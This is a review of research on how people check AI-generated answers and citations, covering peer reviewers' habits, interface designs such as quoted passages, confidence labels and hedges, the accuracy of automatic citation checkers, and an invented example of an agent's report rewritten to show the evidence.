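Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who review papers for academic conferences, then surveyed 203 others who had recently published at leading conferences on AI or human–computer interaction. Reviewers said they checked citations selectively. They were most likely to check those for methods and less likely to check those for background. One interviewee estimated that, without deep knowledge of a field, a reviewer can't verify 90% of its citations.

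In the survey, 87.7% named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations, 63.1% named the difficulty of finding the exact statement in the source, and 40.4% named restricted access to the cited paper. The average paper at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, now has more than 80 citations. At four minutes each, checking them all would take over five hours. Reviewers also get little guidance. Of the 188 who had read the instructions for reviewers, 95 said they didn't mention checking citations, and 14 had seen detailed instructions.

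Reviewers who trusted citations more also reported checking more of them. Baier's account of trust implies that checking is mainly a sign of doubt, which would make the opposite more likely. Perhaps people who value citations both trust and check them. The data are self-reported, and fewer than 5% of invitees completed the survey, so people who care about citations may be overrepresented.

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their references, yet false citations still reach courts. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. The database doesn't show how many lawyers caught such errors in time.

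Blanchard and colleagues review research relevant to the AI advisers that organisations such as companies and hospitals offer to the public. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully, and relying on it, because someone can check an answer and still miss the error. All 18 studies in their summary table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when people rely less on wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they found the error or just became warier.

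Few of the studies observed organisations' own advisers at work, so the review draws mostly on similar tasks. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one trial, medical students who saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice as often as students who saw no warning. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better in an experiment covering three kinds of task. People may check less when they are trying to get something done than when a researcher asks them to judge an answer. None of the studies tested whether people are more sceptical about some subjects than others.

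### Trust after finding a bad source

There is little evidence that finding one bad source makes people distrust later answers. Participants in the experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral didn't become significantly less trusting after being given bad links, but many may not have noticed them.

In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people who saw search results rated the language model lower at the end on qualities such as competence and reliability. Ratings averaged 3.34 out of 5 among people given results and 3.33 among those who searched for themselves, compared with 3.55 among people without search results. The drop was small given that six of the model's nine answers were hallucinated, and the researchers suggest that the extra work of checking may have caused part of it.

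Biswas and Lin found that users who had just questioned or disputed an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do the same in their next relevant reply. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contained more disagreement throughout. Comparisons within the same conversation gave estimates between −2.9 and +7.6 points, depending on the method. The data also don't show whether the first challenge had uncovered a mistake.

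Peer reviewers may react more strongly to citation errors than chatbot users do. One of Fang and colleagues' interviewees said that finding a citation error would change how they saw the paper, and others had become warier of citations since AI-generated references became common. A reviewer judges a paper as a whole, so one false citation casts doubt on the rest, while a chatbot user may judge each answer separately.

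Lower trust in a system doesn't always protect people from its errors. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but AI-generated misinformation still influenced their reasoning.

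## Which interface designs help readers tell good support from bad?

Showing the relevant passage of a source beside a claim is the best-supported design so far. In one experiment, people shown passages judged answers faster than people shown the whole article, and distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well. Most confidence displays raise or lower readers' trust in right and wrong answers alike.

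A good design makes readers accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. If they accept fewer of both, they have only become warier. Accurate, clickable sources came close to this standard in a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, where people accepted fewer wrong answers and probably no fewer right ones.

### Passages, full text and explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at the Australian science agency CSIRO had 162 participants each judge 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The system's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used these about 30% of the time. An explanation by a language model raised trust in the AI that had written the answers.

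One group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search formula picked as the closest match to the answer's wording. The third read the model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement (correct judgements only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
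| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Let c be the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong ones. Then:

answers accepted = 0.7c + 0.3w

correct judgements = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

For the passages, adding the two gives 0.647 + 0.831 = 1.4c + 0.3, so c is about 0.84.

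The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), but people with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 65 percentage points with either the full article or passages and 39 with the explanation. Passages saved 13 seconds a judgement and made people a little stricter, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

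Overall accuracy can make the explanations look good even though people who see them miss more errors. If the system were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, those with explanations would judge about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for those with the full article.

The explanations were also one-sided. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. Explanations that argue both for and against an answer might do less harm. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which such explanations reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

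Passages may work less well for longer answers. The kind of support made no difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and somewhat more accurate than people with passages (p = 0.08). Three paragraphs may not show what an answer leaves out, even when they confirm what it includes.

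Participants had to click a button to see the support, and the researchers excluded the responses of those who rarely did. The results therefore describe people who look at the evidence, which most people who see Google's AI summaries don't do.

### From a link to a quotation

A supporting passage is useful only if readers see it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of ways to attach evidence to AI text, found citations beside the claim in 62% of studies. This placement shows readers which source goes with which sentence. Quotations and matching text marked in colour also show which words of the source are meant to support the claim.

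*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that reveals evidence in steps. The reader can open a citation to see excerpts, then go to the source with the matching evidence highlighted, and from there to the evidence that the source itself cites. Each step takes less effort than searching the whole document that an ordinary AI citation links to, so more readers might take it.

Some evidence suggests that highlighting saves time. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model marks the facts in a question and refers back to them in its answer. People checking arithmetic and reading-comprehension answers worked faster with these marks. *HoT* also cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights reduced the time and effort people needed to make a decision, but poor ones made them less accurate.

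Most comparisons of layouts don't measure whether readers can tell good support from bad. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, readers hovered more over source cards, but that doesn't show that anyone spotted an error. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, people preferred excerpts because they made checking easier and invented content easier to notice. That is a good reason to test excerpts, but people don't always prefer what helps them.

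A quotation can still mislead a reader who misses a qualification, such as the words "in hospitals" in the 1980 letter on addiction. Having software copy the quotation from the source is safer than having the language model write it, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a reference.

### Labels and percentages

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren and colleagues studied displays of confidence by interviewing eight people, surveying 1,000 American users of AI, and then running an experiment with 5,151 more.

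All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

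In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of one conversation, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. It appeared either alone or with one of five additions:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence

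The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right.

People rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers shown with high confidence 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62, so showing high confidence raised ratings as much as being right did. High confidence did not raise ratings significantly more for right answers than for wrong ones.

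Such labels can help only as much as they are accurate. If the system had shown high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one, the gap between right and wrong answers would have doubled to about 0.3 points. With the labels reversed, the gap would have vanished.

The form of the display mattered little. Before people knew whether the answer was right, they trusted it most with a confidence label and least with a percentage, but the difference was small (d = 0.13). Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Ratings often did not differ from those for an answer with nothing added.

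The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked again. Trust no longer differed significantly between displays (p = 0.115), but it was almost two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This isn't surprising, because people who know whether an answer is correct don't need an estimate. Ordinary users seldom find out, so the small effects measured before participants were told are the ones that apply to them.

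Trust fell more after a display of high confidence (0.57 points) than after one of low confidence (0.41 points), and the researchers suggest that systems should err on the side of caution. But high confidence also tended to raise people's initial ratings, which left more room for them to fall.

### Green and orange text

Li and Aral tested uncertainty highlighting on 817 people. They coloured statements green if the references were valid and orange if they found conflicting evidence online. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on the seven-point scale, while references raised it by 0.091.

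According to the paper's abstract, highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but nobody saw green on its own. Each response had either both colours or only orange, and those with only orange scored 0.338 points lower. If people saw the two versions equally often, the version with both colours scored about 0.01 points above no highlighting. If they saw orange alone a third of the time, the version with both colours scored about 0.04 below. Orange therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss. Since adding green to orange raised the score by a third of a point, green alone might well raise trust.

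Some of the lost trust was probably deserved, because the orange highlighting marked claims that other sources disputed. Highlighting significantly lowered trust in the responses on inflation and vaccines, which both misused their sources, and also in the responses on taxes, healthcare and climate change. Li and Aral asked about each response as a whole, so their data can't show whether people doubted the orange sentences in particular. People who saw highlighting also spent less time on each response.

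Earlier results are mixed. *When Should I Trust This?* cites one study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers, and another in which colouring text by factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust.

A made-up number can also change trust. Li and Aral told some people that a certain percentage of users had found the information helpful, but picked the percentage at random. Responses with a figure between 5% and 35% scored about 0.2 points lower for trust than those with a figure between 65% and 95%.

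### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also state its doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

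People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and answered 63.9% of the questions correctly. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI answered the most questions correctly (74.2%) because the AI was wrong half the time.

The researchers also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. The figures for wrong answers below are 100% minus the share that people got right.

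| Kind of hedge | Right answers accepted, without hedge | Right answers accepted, with hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without hedge | Wrong answers accepted, with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge made people warier of right and wrong answers alike. The first-person hedge cut the odds of accepting an answer by about 30%, from 11.8 to 8.3 for right answers and from 1.3 to 0.9 for wrong ones. Acceptance of right answers fell by only 3 percentage points, because people almost always accepted them, while acceptance of wrong answers fell by 8. Accuracy therefore rose with an AI that was wrong half the time. With one that was right nine times in ten, the same random hedge would lower accuracy by about 0.9 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 8.4 = 1.9 points. These comparisons were exploratory, and their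 margins of error are wide.

First-person hedges also led more people to look for other evidence, raising the share who said they had searched the internet for themselves from 23.0% to 34.1%. A search can turn up the right answer even if the hedge was random. But people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges).

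Hedges would work better if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models' expressions of doubt matched their errors poorly.

### How software checks a citation

Automatic checkers are meant to assess an answer's citations before the reader does. A typical checker splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citation and tests whether the link opens. It then gives a language model the claim and the text of the page, and asks whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim.

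*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives an example in which an answer describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. The citation is relevant because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the answer because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

That study tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The researchers had planted errors and misleading sources, and only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The models' F1 scores for judging support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of passed citations that are valid with the share of valid citations that pass. The differences between models could be due to chance.

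F1 doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes, but each model's published scores are enough to estimate how often it made each kind. The eight models judged between 85% and 92% of the pairs correctly, while a checker that rejected everything would have been right on 82%. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 3% of the invalid citations and rejected about 32% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% and rejected about 18%.

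The correct labels are hard to determine. Six language models proposed labels, which a person reviewed. Where the models disagreed about support, none matched the person's decision more than 67% of the time. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also found that models disagree about citation support. It argues that a majority vote doesn't solve this, because each model has its own threshold and a vote doesn't establish a correct answer to compare them with.

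Other tests also suggest that automatic checkers are useful but fallible. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which a specially trained GPT-3.5 scored 80%. In *CiteEval* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.73 for single statements and 0.67 for whole responses. Scores from different tests aren't comparable because each test has its own mix of easy and hard cases. Hard cases are common in law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) uses citations to real legal authorities to test whether models can tell if the cited page supports the statement.

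### What a tick is worth

Suppose that 75 of every 100 citations are valid and that a checker is right 90% of the time about valid and invalid ones alike. It puts a tick beside 67.5 valid citations and 2.5 invalid ones, on average. The share of ticked citations that are invalid is

2.5 / (67.5 + 2.5) = 3.6%

compared with 25% before the check. Of the 30 citations without a tick, 22.5 are invalid and 7.5 are fine, so a reader who dismissed them all would be wrong about a quarter of them.

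The kinds of mistake matter as much as their number. At the error rates calculated above, about 1.4% of the citations Opus ticked would be invalid, but it would withhold the tick from a third of the valid ones. About 5.4% of the citations GPT-5.4-mini ticked would be invalid, but it would withhold the tick from fewer than a fifth of the valid ones.

Readers could come to treat a tick as a sign of rigor that replaces checking. To some extent, checking less is sensible if the checker is as accurate as assumed. Under the earlier assumptions about what checking costs, a 25% chance of error makes a four-minute check worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $10. At 3.6%, the threshold rises to $70. But a tick from a poor checker looks the same as one from an accurate checker.

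The closest experimental evidence comes from the CSIRO group with explanations, who believed that a second AI had checked the answers and accepted 60% of the wrong ones. In Law and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, red marks from a checker that made no mistakes sharply lowered the ratings of wrong statements. Automatic checks can therefore make readers more or less likely to accept wrong answers, depending on how good the checks are.

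Readers may also take a tick to mean that the claim is true, when it means only that the source contains the claim. Showing the passage beside the verdict would let readers check the verdict and overrule it, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

### Making readers stop and think

Another approach slows readers down on purpose with what researchers call cognitive forcing functions, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's or asking them to consider why the AI might be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses serve the same purpose.

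*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance, compared with the usual explanations. People often found the most effective measures frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also tire people, worsen their performance or lower their trust in the system.

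Committing to a view first especially helps people reading a well-presented answer, because they do so before seeing any sign of rigor. It works only when they know enough to form a view, so it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of an unfamiliar drug.

A system could interrupt readers only for doubtful claims. Suppose a person reads the passages behind all 100 citations in the example above, at the 33 seconds per judgement in the CSIRO study, and catches the same 81% of errors. This takes 55 minutes and misses about 5 of the 25 invalid citations. Reading only the passages for the 30 citations without a tick takes less than 17 minutes and misses about 7. Saving 38 minutes might be worth missing two more errors, though the CSIRO participants were judging extracted facts, and citations may be harder to judge.

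### Rounding to the real uncertainty

A system could also stop giving more digits than its evidence supports. None of the experiments described so far tests whether this helps people accept true figures and reject false ones. Those on round numbers and stated ranges measured memory, estimation and trust. The main reason to round is therefore to avoid overstating the evidence.

### One report, before and after

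The following report by an AI agent and its sources are invented. The report builds on the earlier example of a town's survey about a new bus route.

> Demand for the proposed hospital bus is strong. A survey found that 67.5% of residents would use it [1], and a similar route in Milford cut car trips by 12.38% [2]. The town should approve the route.

A version that follows the designs above might read:

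> Before you read on, note whether you would approve the route.  
> Demand looks likely, but the survey was small. Of the 40 residents who replied, 27 said they would use the bus, so the share in the whole town is probably between half and four fifths.  
> Survey [1], question 3: "Would you use a direct bus to the hospital?" Yes 27, no 13.  
> I'm not sure, but a similar route in Milford may have reduced car trips there, which fell by about 12%.  
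> Milford report [2], page 4: "Car trips fell by 12.38% in the year the bus route opened and hospital parking charges doubled."  
> Automatic check: this passage does not show that the bus caused the fall.

With the first version, a reader has to open the Milford report and find page 4 to learn about the parking charges. Some of the changes have more experimental support than others.

| Change | Closest evidence | Experimental support |
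|---|---|---|
| Quoting the passage beside the claim | Irons and colleagues found that passages were faster than the full text, with about the same ability to tell right from wrong | Yes, for people who look at the passages |
| Hedging in the first person | Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers | Yes, but people also accepted slightly fewer right ones |
| Marking a citation that fails a check | Law and colleagues' red marks lowered the ratings of wrong statements | Partial, since their checker was always right |
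| Asking for a decision first | Earlier work on cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance | Yes for the general approach, at a cost in satisfaction |
| Giving counts and a range instead of 67.5% | Ranges cost a number little trust | None for telling right from wrong |
| Rounding 12.38% to about 12% | Round numbers were easier to recall and use | None for telling right from wrong |

The second version is more than three times as long. The agent could shorten it by hiding the quotations behind a click, but most readers would then never see them.
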